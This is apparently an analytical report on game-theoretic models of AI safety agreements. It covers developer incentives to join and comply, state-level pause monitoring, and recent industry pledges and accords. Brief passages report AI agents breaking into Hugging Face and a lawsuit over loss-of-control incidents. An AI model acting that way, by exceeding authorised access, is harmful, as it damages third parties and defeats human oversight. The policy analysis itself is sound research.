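The fourth candidate in the example may not want to join, even though it would raise the coalition's net benefit by 0.6. It holds 4% of the compute, so its membership would add 4 in safety value, at a cost of 3.4. If it paid the whole cost and received only a tenth of the added value, it would lose 3. The other members might then have to pay it to join, and they would need to agree on who pays.

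The coalition size that is best for members can be far from the size that actually forms. In *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements*, McEvoy and Stranlund (2006) modelled identical countries that decide whether to join a treaty and pay for an independent inspectorate. Suppose there are ten countries, and each member spends 3 on following the rules, which gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. A member that cheats saves 3 but loses 1, so the expected fine must be at least 2 to deter it. If the fine is 4, inspectors have to audit each member with a probability of 50%. Suppose this costs each member 2.

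Each member now pays 5 in total and needs four other members to break even. McEvoy and Stranlund's model predicts that exactly five countries will join. If one of the five left, the remaining four would do better without a treaty, so the agreement would collapse. In a larger coalition, a country could leave without causing a collapse, and it would save 5 while losing only 1. Yet the members' combined net benefit is zero with five members and would reach its maximum of 50 if all ten countries joined.

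If inspections were free, three members would be enough to break even, and the model predicts a coalition of three. Expensive verification makes the predicted coalition larger, whereas a higher charge per member lowers the peak in the ten-candidate example under proportional value. Expensive verification also makes agreements rarer. If only four countries were relevant, they would form a coalition when inspections were free but not when each had to pay 2. Unreliable inspectors raise the required number of members further. If they wrongly accused 10% of the honest members they audited and cleared 10% of the cheats, each member would have to pay 2.5 for the same deterrence, and the treaty would need six members to be worthwhile.

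When inspections cost 2 each, the five countries that join gain nothing overall, since each pays 5 and receives 5. The five that stay outside also receive 5 each but pay nothing.

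## When a developer gains by joining and following the rules

In the last example, the fine had to be large enough to stop members from cheating. But honest members may be fined by mistake, so a fine that large may also keep honest developers from joining.

A model posted on an online forum in August 2026 makes this conflict easy to calculate. It separates the reasons a developer might refuse to join from the reasons it might cheat, but the model can't predict what a real company would do. Its author has no formal training in game theory, used AI to check the arithmetic and chose all the numbers for illustration.

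### The fine window

Let V be what membership is worth to the developer, C the cost of following the rules, G the extra gain from breaking them and H the cost of hiding the violation. F is the fine, or an equivalent loss such as a withdrawn licence. A cheat suffers this loss with probability q, and an honest member suffers it by mistake with probability e. (Several of these letters had other meanings in earlier sections.) The developer's payoffs are

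joining and following the rules = V − C − e × F

joining and cheating = V + G − H − q × F

staying out = 0

A cheat enjoys the value of membership too, so V drops out of the comparison between following the rules and cheating. As long as q is larger than e, following the rules pays better if

F > (G + C − H) / (q − e)

Honest membership also has to be worth more than staying out, which sets an upper limit:

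F < (V − C) / e

Between these two bounds lies the range of fines that deter cheats without driving honest members away. Its upper end depends on coverage, because V grows as more of the world's compute comes under the agreement. The model assumes that V = V₀ + D × c, where V₀ is the value of membership at zero coverage, D is what full coverage adds and c is effective coverage. Joining then pays if

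c > (C + e × F − V₀) / D

In the paper's example, V₀ is 0, D is 0.80 and coverage (c) is 0.60, so membership is worth 0.48. Following the rules costs 0.20. Cheating brings in an extra 0.35, but hiding it costs 0.10. A member that cheats has a 50% chance of being fined, and one that follows the rules has a 6% chance. Following the rules is better than both cheating and staying out if the fine is between 1.02 and 4.67. The example uses a fine of 1.46, which makes following the rules better than each alternative by 0.192. With that fine, a developer gains by joining only if coverage is above 36%.

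The table shows how these two margins respond when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Following the rules minus cheating | Joining minus staying out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| Fine halved | −0.129 | 0.236 |
| Chance of punishing a cheat halved | −0.173 | 0.192 |
| Coverage halved, to 30% | 0.192 | −0.048 |
| Extra gain from cheating up by half | 0.017 | 0.192 |
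| Cost of following the rules up by half | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| Chance of a mistaken fine up by half | 0.149 | 0.149 |

A larger fine can make up for weak detection but not for low coverage. If a cheat had a 25% chance of being punished, the fine would have to exceed 2.37, which is still well below the upper limit. At 30% coverage, the upper limit falls to 0.67, so any fine that deterred cheats would also keep honest developers out.

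The chance of punishment is lower than the chance of detection, because members still have to agree that a violation took place and then act on it. Random checks of chips might find evidence of a forbidden run 90% of the time. If punishment always followed, a fine of 0.54 would be enough.

The coverage threshold also makes an agreement hard to start. Every developer might be glad to belong to one that covered 60% of the world's compute, yet none would want to be the first member. A benefit that doesn't depend on other members would solve this. If that benefit, V₀, were 0.29 instead of zero, the first developer would gain by joining alone.

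### When outsiders benefit too

The model gives a developer outside the agreement nothing, however high coverage is. This is its most doubtful assumption, because it rules out free-riding. An extension of the original model gives outsiders a benefit of b × c. The developer then joins only if

c > (C + e × F − V₀) / (D − b)

When b is 0.4, coverage is worth half as much to outsiders as to members, and the threshold doubles from 36% to about 72%. At 60% coverage, the developer stays out because it would get 0.24 by doing so and 0.192 by joining and following the rules. The fine is 1.46 throughout the table.

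| Outsiders' benefit (b) | Coverage needed before joining pays | Choice at 60% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | join |
| 0.2 | 48% | join |
| 0.4 | 72% | stay out |
| 0.6 | joining never pays | stay out |

If outsiders receive more than about 64% of the benefit that members get from coverage, no level of coverage is high enough. A smaller fine doesn't make the agreement work either. At 60% coverage and b = 0.4, the upper limit is again 0.67, below the 1.02 needed to deter cheating.

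The size of b depends on what the agreement provides. Outsiders also benefit from protection against a catastrophe, but members can keep shared testing methods to themselves. Under a limit on training, outsiders might also win customers from members that hold back their models. If that made b larger than D, each new member would make staying out more attractive.

These results treat coverage as fixed, which is reasonable for a small developer, but a large developer raises coverage significantly by joining. If the others already cover 60%, a developer with more than about 6% of the relevant compute would gain by joining even with b at 0.4, because its own membership makes it noticeably safer. The largest developers may therefore join when smaller ones won't.

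### The Seoul commitments and the EU code

Companies have never had to decide whether to join an agreement like this, but they have decided several times whether to accept outside scrutiny. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few more signed later. The signatories promised to support outside testing of their models (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). Nobody could fine a company for breaking this promise, so the number of signatories shows little about what companies would accept if the rules were enforced.

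The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers signatories a more definite reward. The EU's AI Act already places duties on companies that provide such models in Europe, and the code is a voluntary way to show they comply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they prove compliance by other means. This reward belongs in the model's V₀ because a company receives it no matter how few others sign.

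On 1 August 2025, Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21, including Anthropic, plus xAI for one of the three chapters. Some names had disappeared, including Accexible, which was on the Commission's list in April 2026. All the large companies that Kroet named were still listed.

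Meta refused to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Euronews (2025) reported that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025). Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek also had not signed, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

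xAI's choice is informative because it accepted the chapter written for the most advanced models. Its objection was to particular costs, and a code that came only as a single package might have lost it altogether. A compute agreement could likewise separate the declaration of chips from more intrusive checks, although members would then have to decide how much a partial signature was worth.

### The embedded-evaluator pledges

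In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea, and CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that most of the largest American technology companies supported it. Supporting the idea is much easier than admitting evaluators, and the two companies that made specific promises have carried them out differently.

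On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access like that of its own employees. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without the company's approval, apart from limited redactions, such as customer data and some details of model design. These terms come from Anthropic's own account and won't be properly tested until METR writes a report that the company would have preferred not to see.

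On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators. Altman had promised "employee-like access", but the terms are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months under scoped access rules, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and choose which employees Apollo speaks to.

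Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He also describes a useful protection in Apollo's terms. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell the public that it refused. An inspectorate with a similar right could report that a member had blocked a question,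 even if it couldn't reveal the answer.

Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. In the model, such fear lowers the chance of catching a cheat.

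Money could have the same effect. Koivula and Tlaie warn that small evaluators may come to depend on the companies they assess, and compare them with Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, about as much as the IAEA spends on all its work. But Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

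### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with President Trump. They promised four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models, a team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* calls the accord legally unenforceable, though the accord's text leaves open turning the measures into law.

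Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the meeting, but their companies did not sign, for unclear reasons. Microsoft doesn't seem to object to outside scrutiny in general. The newsletter Superintelligence reports that Microsoft signed agreements letting British and American government institutes test its models before release.

| Company | EU code, September 2026 | White House accord |
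|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | signed | signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | signed | did not sign |
| xAI | signed one chapter of three | signed |
| Meta | refused | signed |
| Nvidia | not on the list | signed |

Meta rejected the European code but helped to write the American accord. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg circulated the draft, which contained no penalties or timeline, before the meeting. In the forum model, the burden of following the rules is fixed, but a company that helps to write them can keep that burden low for itself.

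The gap in the accord's coverage is much smaller when compute is counted by who uses it than by who owns it. Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign, owned about 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But the five developers that used the most compute all signed, or their parent companies did.

The promises have since become more specific. On 3 December, the White House met the same six companies, with SpaceX representing xAI, which it owns. They agreed to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The White House named no new companies.

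### Whether companies waited for each other

If companies joined as the model predicts, some would hold back until enough others had signed. Altman's response to Amodei is the clearest sign of this. A promise to admit evaluators is less risky for OpenAI if its closest competitor has made the same promise. But OpenAI was also under pressure to reassure the public, because in July its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman might have made the promise even if Amodei had said nothing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's later announcement tied the pilot to the White House accord, and Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge.

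The other cases fit conditional joining less well. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU code early, but that did not persuade Meta. Meta and xAI both objected to the rules themselves, and neither complained that too few others had signed, so C seems to have mattered more to them than coverage. Companies may not state their real reasons, though, and it would be awkward to tell a regulator that they were waiting for their competitors to sign.

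It is also hard to tell from a signature whether a company will follow the rules. With no fine, the model's coverage threshold falls to 25%, so joining is easy, but a company then gains 0.45 more by cheating than by following the rules. Companies would sign whether or not they intended to comply. Damage to a company's reputation may act as a fine, but nobody has measured how large it is.

No company in these cases had to let a foreign government's inspectors count its chips, and none accepted a common limit on training. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish, but the company says it will give evaluators deep access to such information. That is mildly encouraging for confidential verification, though it doesn't show that Anthropic would trust an inspectorate that included its competitors' governments.

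### When the law removes the choice

A government can change the calculation by making it costly to stay out. Let L be what a developer loses outside the agreement, such as a licence to train large models or access to a market. The upper limit on the fine becomes

F < (V − C − b × c + L) / e

In the extended example with b at 0.4 and coverage of 60%, a loss of 0.1 raises this limit from 0.67 to 2.33, so fines between 1.02 and 2.33 work again. With a fine of 1.46, any loss above about 0.05 makes the developer join.

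The EU's rules work partly in this way. Meta could refuse the code, but the AI Act still applies to it, and to xAI in the areas covered by the two chapters xAI rejected. To escape the Act, a company would have to keep its models out of the European market. That would be expensive for Meta but much less expensive for a developer with few European customers.

The law of a developer's home country is harder to escape, because moving staff and data centres abroad costs far more than giving up one market. If the United States required a licence for every training run above a threshold, American developers would have to comply, move or break the law. So far the federal government has mostly left the decision to companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme that Trump ordered in June, under which the government tests advanced models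 before release. Individual states can still act. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face.

A legal duty to join does nothing by itself to stop cheating. The minimum fine in the example stays at 1.02, because a developer that must join still compares following the rules with secretly breaking them. The threat of losing a licence can act as a very large fine, but only if the government is willing to carry it out. A government that sees its leading developer as a national asset may prefer not to look closely, which gives other members a reason to want their own inspectors present.

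Governments can also push developers away from stricter rules. The National (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had refused to remove protections from its technology under White House pressure. A developer whose government opposed an international agreement could at most give an outside auditor access.

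## How much monitoring two leading states will accept, and for how long

No one can fine the United States or China the way a government can fine a developer. If one of them secretly broke an agreement to pause AI development, the other could respond by resuming its own development, but this helps only if it discovers the violation in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much monitoring two such states need to deter each other from cheating and how much they would accept.

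In Gan's working paper, both states stop improving their models but continue safety research and keep installing chips. The leader starts six months ahead of the follower. Gan uses a three-year pause as his example, and offers the calculation as a test for proposals such as Plan A, whose pause would last five years.

### The four payoffs

Each state can pause or secretly advance, which gives it four possible payoffs:

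C = both states pause

T = it advances and the other does not respond in time

R = both states race

S = it keeps waiting while the other advances

(These letters replace their earlier meanings.) In Gan's example, each state values its survival at 1 and full strategic control of AI at 4, and the two share control equally if both pause or both race. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys all this value is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Therefore

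C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0

S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Gan chose all these numbers for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control.

Without monitoring, each state does better by advancing, because it gets 3.2 rather than 2.5 if the other pauses and 1.0 rather than 0.6 if the other advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although they would get 2.5 each if both paused. The difference of 1.5 is the most that either would give up for monitoring that made a pause possible.

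### The least that deters and the most that states will pay

*Monitoring intensity*, m, is the expected number of findings per month if a member is cheating. Let w be the response window in months. If findings arrive at random, a cheat escapes notice for the whole window with probability e^(−m × w) and gets T. Otherwise the other state restarts, and the cheat gets R. Cheating doesn't pay if

e^(−m × w) × T + (1 − e^(−m × w)) × R ≤ C

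which gives the lowest intensity that deters:

m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w

With the payoffs above, the logarithm is 0.383. A twelve-month window then requires 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

Each state also has to pay for the monitoring. If one unit of intensity costs it k, it prefers the agreement to a race only if C − k × m is at least R. The highest intensity it will accept is therefore

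m ≤ (C − R) / k

Gan sets k at 27, so the limit is 0.056 findings a month. An agreement is possible if the required intensity doesn't exceed the acceptable one:

ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w ≤ (C − R) / k

This holds as long as the response window is at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. He calls cooperation *supportable* when the condition holds. If the two states differ, the higher of their requirements must be below the lower of their limits.

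At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, because a state that cheats loses 1.5 if the other finds out in time and gains only 0.7 if it doesn't. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Catching at least half of all breakouts would take 0.058 findings a month, slightly more than either state would accept. A 90% chance of detection, the target in several of the sampling calculations earlier, would take 0.19 a month, more than three times the most either would accept.

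Deterrence also requires that a state would resume racing if it discovered a breakout. Here it would, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. Both states can still end up racing, because if each government expects the other to cheat, both will cheat, however good the inspectors are.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspections of whole AI laboratories already make a US–China slowdown technically possible, and that only political will remains in question. In Gan's model, however, two governments that both want a pause may still refuse effective monitoring because they would lose more from the monitoring than they would gain from the pause.

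### Why the window gets shorter

The follower begins six months behind but needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. In Gan's calibration, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from *diffusion*, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. As the gap closes, the follower has less to learn from the leader and must rely more on its own slower research.

That research speeds up as the follower installs more chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. A secret project that started a year into the pause would begin with the same models as one that started on the first day, but its own research would run twice as fast. The table shows how this changes the agreement.

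| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Each state's payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, the window is shorter than 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but both states would then do better by racing, which yields 1.0. The follower's best model would be exactly as far behind the leader's as on the first day, so a government watching only that gap would see no reason for concern.

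If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months and the states could sustain cooperation until month 31.8. The monitoring condition still holds at that point, but the model no longer applies because the rest of the three-year pause is shorter than the time the follower needs to catch up. The leader would restart on schedule before the follower could overtake it. If monitoring cost twice as much, the states would need a window of 13.8 months but have only twelve, so the agreement could never start.

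The most obvious remedy is to stop adding chips. In this model, that would keep the window close to its original length, though better algorithms could still shorten it. If an agreement lets members keep building, they also gain a growing stock of compute that they could use for development if the agreement collapsed. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that this could make progress very fast once an agreement ended. The group's Plan A addresses this risk with an arrangement it calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

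Gan's growth rate may be too high. He assumes compute doubles every six months, or quadruples in a year, but OpenAI's stock was growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year, according to Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025). With the same six-month lag and initial twelve-month window, refitting Gan's equations to a stock that triples every year, roughly as the world's did in 2025, moves the last supportable date to about month 23. At OpenAI's rate, the window would still be long enough at about month 29, when the approaching restart ends the calculation. Gan gives neither date, but the same method reproduces his result of month 10.9 for compute that doubles every three months.

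### What the dates depend on

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| A state needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| A state needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55% of control instead of half | 10.8 |
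| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| AI takes twice as long to develop at full speed | 19.1 |

A shared commitment to safety research helps by making a pause safer. When Gan adds this commitment to the example, the chance of catastrophe during a mutual pause falls from 10% to 6.8%, which makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting. Verifying the research would add to monitoring costs, but the agreement would still last longer than in the original example unless those costs rose by more than 27%.

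The initial twelve-month window is a judgment. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The MIRI team estimated around six months. If MIRI is right, the window would start below 6.89 months, and an agreement at Gan's monitoring cost could not begin.

The dates also depend on how dangerous governments think AI is, and greater fear doesn't always help cooperation. Gan's example uses milder risks than the scenario it is based on, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% in a race and 2.3% after a completed three-year pause. Under that scenario's figures, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart would not be credible and no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race would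 be survivable enough to make the threat credible, but by month 10.4 the window would be too short. If the risk in a race were only 28%, the threat would be credible at once, but the states would gain so little from pausing that cooperation would last only to month 0.1.

Gan counts a secret advance as successful once the follower overtakes the leader's frozen models, because he assumes that the leader then loses its strategic position. In his simulation, however, a leader that waited the full three years before restarting would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. The time the follower takes to overtake the leader therefore matters most if a temporary lead is dangerous, for instance because it would let the follower carry out an attack. If only finishing first matters, the follower in this simulation could not win by cheating.

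The model assumes that findings are always true, so no state restarts because of a false alarm. It counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets that inspections may expose. Including either false alarms or exposed secrets would probably make the agreement end sooner.

The effect of renewing the pause repeatedly is less clear. Gan thinks repetition could make agreement easier, since a state that cheated would also lose the benefits of future cooperation. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that repetition increases the incentive to compete. In Root's single-round game between the United States and China, each state's best policy is to sabotage the other, an option that the states in Gan's model don't have. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model only when it includes risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse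 or loss of control.

### Rivals that are nearly equal

A follower with as much compute as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of twelve. It would rely on its own research, which doesn't slow down as the gap closes and gets faster with every new chip. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, well more than the states in Gan's example would accept. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could at least begin, because it would then require only 3.45 months, less than the 4.4 the follower needs to catch up.

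If two states have equally good models, there is no gap between them and whichever one cheats is ahead immediately, so Gan asks instead how large a lead would be decisive. Cooperation can be sustained until month 12.4 if a decisive lead is twelve months of full-speed progress, but never if six months is enough. The same reasoning applies to the leader in the main example. Gan assumes that the leader's own secret advance would always take twelve months to succeed, but if that period also shrank as the leader added chips, the agreement would again end at month 12.4.

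China may be closer to equality with the United States than Gan's follower is with the leader. At the same level of capability, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed, which corresponds to 1.7% of the leader's compute. China has received about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States. If its researchers used each chip as well as American researchers do, their work would run at about 37% of the American speed under Gan's assumptions. In his results, the last supportable date is month 8.0 for a follower at 27% and month 2.5 for one at 42%, so the date for China would fall between the two.

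The leader can lengthen the window by protecting its knowledge. Halving the rate of diffusion raises the follower's catch-up time at the start from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, for instance by restricting its access to chips, raises it to 13.5. Plan A would instead make all AI research public, which would make monitoring easier but might also mean that the states needed more of it.

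### Adding a third state

Gan's model stops at two states, but it is simple to extend. Suppose that all members accept one common monitoring intensity. Then

required intensity = the highest value of ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w among the members

acceptable intensity = the lowest value of (C − R) / k among the members

If a third state joins and nothing else changes, the most monitoring that any member requires can only rise or stay the same, and the lowest limit that any member sets on monitoring can only fall or stay the same. Adding a state therefore makes the agreement easier to sustain only if the new member makes membership more valuable to the others.

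Suppose the founders both have twelve-month windows, and the third state has the same payoffs and costs but is close enough to the frontier that a secret advance would succeed within six months. Adding the third state raises the required intensity from 0.032 to 0.064 findings a month. This is above the limit of 0.056, so the agreement that worked for the two founders would fail.

The agreement works again if the third state's membership raises each member's gain from cooperating from 1.5 to about 1.56 and leaves the breakout payoff unchanged. The requirement then falls to 0.057 and the limit rises to 0.058. With Gan's payoffs, the chance of catastrophe during the pause would have to fall from 10% to 8% to raise the gain that much. But a successful breakout might also become more valuable, since the cheat would get ahead of two restrained rivals. If the breakout payoff rose by the same amount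 as the gain from cooperating, that gain would have to reach about 1.62 for the agreement to work.

A third serious contender for control of AI would cause a larger problem. If three states each expected a third of the control instead of half, and the chances of catastrophe didn't change, pausing would be worth 1.9 and racing 0.6, while a successful breakout would still be worth 3.2. The critical window would grow to 14.4 months, longer than the founders' twelve months. A state that discovered a breakout would also get 0.6 whether it restarted or waited, so its threat to restart would not be very credible. Leaving the third contender out of the agreement would not solve the problem, because it could overtake both founders while they paused.

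Countries far behind the frontier are easier to include because they would need so long to catch up that they wouldn't raise the required intensity. They could still lower the acceptable intensity if they had to pay as much as the founders. A small country that gained 0.3 from the agreement and paid 27 per unit of intensity would accept only 0.011 findings a month, too few to deter anyone. However, it might cost a tenth as much to monitor because it has few chips to inspect, which would raise its limit to 0.111.

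Members could also monitor each state only as closely as necessary. In the example with one six-month window, inspectors would aim for 0.032 findings a month in each founder and 0.064 in the third state. If every state paid for its own monitoring, the third would owe 1.72, more than its gain of 1.5, and would refuse to join. The founders would owe only 0.86 each and could easily cover the third state's shortfall of 0.22. If all three split the total equally, each would pay 1.15 and still gain 0.35 from membership.

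Unequal inspection is therefore much less burdensome than a common standard, but the third state would have to accept twice as many findings a month as the United States and China. It might see this as an insult or an attempt to learn its secrets. Borrowing from nuclear inspections, the agreement could apply one rule to every state, basing the level of inspection on how quickly that state could overtake the frozen models.

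### Whether the leader would enter

Governments that believe they are winning may see little reason to stop. Two other models of a contest between two states produce opposite results about when the leader would agree to stop, partly because they are based on different assumptions about what happens to its lead.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, consider agreements enforced through flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are tamper-resistant processors that report or restrict what an AI chip does. They assign a value of 1 to cooperation and a value of 0 both to losing the race and to a catastrophe. A state enters if

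value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning < 1

In Aarne and Petrie's example, winning is worth 1.5 and an unrestrained race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, so a state joins the agreement if its chance of winning is below 74%. They write that even a state with an 80% chance of winning might join, given plausible values. In their example, that state would join only if the chance of catastrophe were above about 17%, because at 10% racing is worth 1.08 to it, compared with 1 for joining. They also state that cooperation is stable whatever the odds of winning once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 divided by the value of winning, which is 67% here, but their inequality gives a threshold of 33%.

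Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study a moratorium on superintelligence. Two states choose once and simultaneously whether to race, with a 15% chance that the winner loses control of its AI, or to pause and take full precautions. Whether a pause is rational depends on how bad a loss of control would be compared with the benefit of winning safely, which they set at 1. They describe four "strategic worlds":

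- *Safe Harmony*: both states pause.
- *Preemption*: both states race.
- *Trust*: each state prefers a mutual pause but will race if it expects the other to race.
- *Subversion*: the leader pauses, and the laggard races to overtake it.

The table uses their formulas for a winner-take-all contest that the state with the better technology is very likely to win. The figures show how harmful a loss of control must be for each world to arise.

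| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 90% | below 1.0 | never | 1.0 to 3.7 | above 3.7 |

A leader with an 80% chance of winning would match its rival's pause if it thought a loss of control was at least 0.04 times as bad as winning was good. It would probably win anyway, so racing would add more danger than advantage. The laggard would match the leader's pause only if it thought a loss of control was more than 3.1 times as bad as winning was good.

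Gan's payoffs support the same conclusion. If the leader expected 80% of control and the other inputs stayed the same, it would get 3.58 from a mutual pause and only 3.2 from a successful breakout, so it would have no reason to cheat. The follower, expecting 20%, would have such a strong incentive to cheat that the agreement would need a response window of about 22 months.

| | Gan | Roussel and colleagues | Aarne and Petrie |
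|---|---|---|---|
| What the leader keeps under an agreement | its larger share of control | its better chance of winning | no more than the other state |
| Monitoring | deters cheating, at a price | left out | reduces a cheat's chance of winning, at no cost |
| Losing to the rival | better than catastrophe | better than catastrophe | as bad as catastrophe |
| The reluctant state in a lopsided contest | the follower | the follower | the leader |

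The agreement's terms would determine which of these pictures is more accurate. A pause that froze both countries' models would preserve the American lead for a while, as Gan and Roussel and colleagues assume. A deal that shared the technology or guaranteed a balance of power would eliminate that lead, as in Aarne and Petrie's model, and give the United States more reason to refuse.

Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are coming to see a loss of control as more damaging. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes, mostly from 2023 and 2024. Trump's remarks in September 2026 suggest that this concern has not yet outweighed the wish to stay ahead. Roussel and colleagues also expect that more contenders would make a moratorium less feasible, consistent with the three-state example above.

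Whichever state is reluctant could ask for compensation. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could offer concessions to a leader that would rather race. In their example, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would need concessions that made cooperation at least 8% more valuable to it. In the other two models, the leader would have to offer the concessions.

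## Why states stop joining even when the world would gain

In an agreement between only two rivals, neither can free-ride on the other's restraint, because the pause ends as soon as either one withdraws. In a larger group, states can free-ride, and membership may stop growing long before it reaches the size that would be best for the world as a whole. Economists first worked out where membership stops growing by studying companies that fix prices.

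### Internal and external stability

*On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry of identical firms, some of which form a cartel. Members cut their output to raise the price. Firms outside the cartel sell at the same high price and increase their output, so they always earn more than members. The economist George Stigler had already noticed this problem with mergers, writing that a merger's promoter could expect from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation."

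A cartel can still hold together, because a firm that leaves will produce more and push the price down. If this costs the firm more than it gains from the extra sales, it stays. Let P(n) be what each member gets when there are n members, and Q(n) what each outsider gets. A coalition is *internally stable* if no member gains by leaving:

P(n) ≥ Q(n − 1)

It is *externally stable* if no outsider gains by joining:

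Q(n) ≥ P(n + 1)

A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. D'Aspremont and colleagues proved that an industry with a finite number of firms always has at least one stable coalition. If firms are added one at a time to a coalition that starts with a single member, it becomes stable when the next firm would not gain by joining or no firms are left. But a stable coalition may be very small. In one of their examples, it has three members whether the industry has four firms or four hundred.

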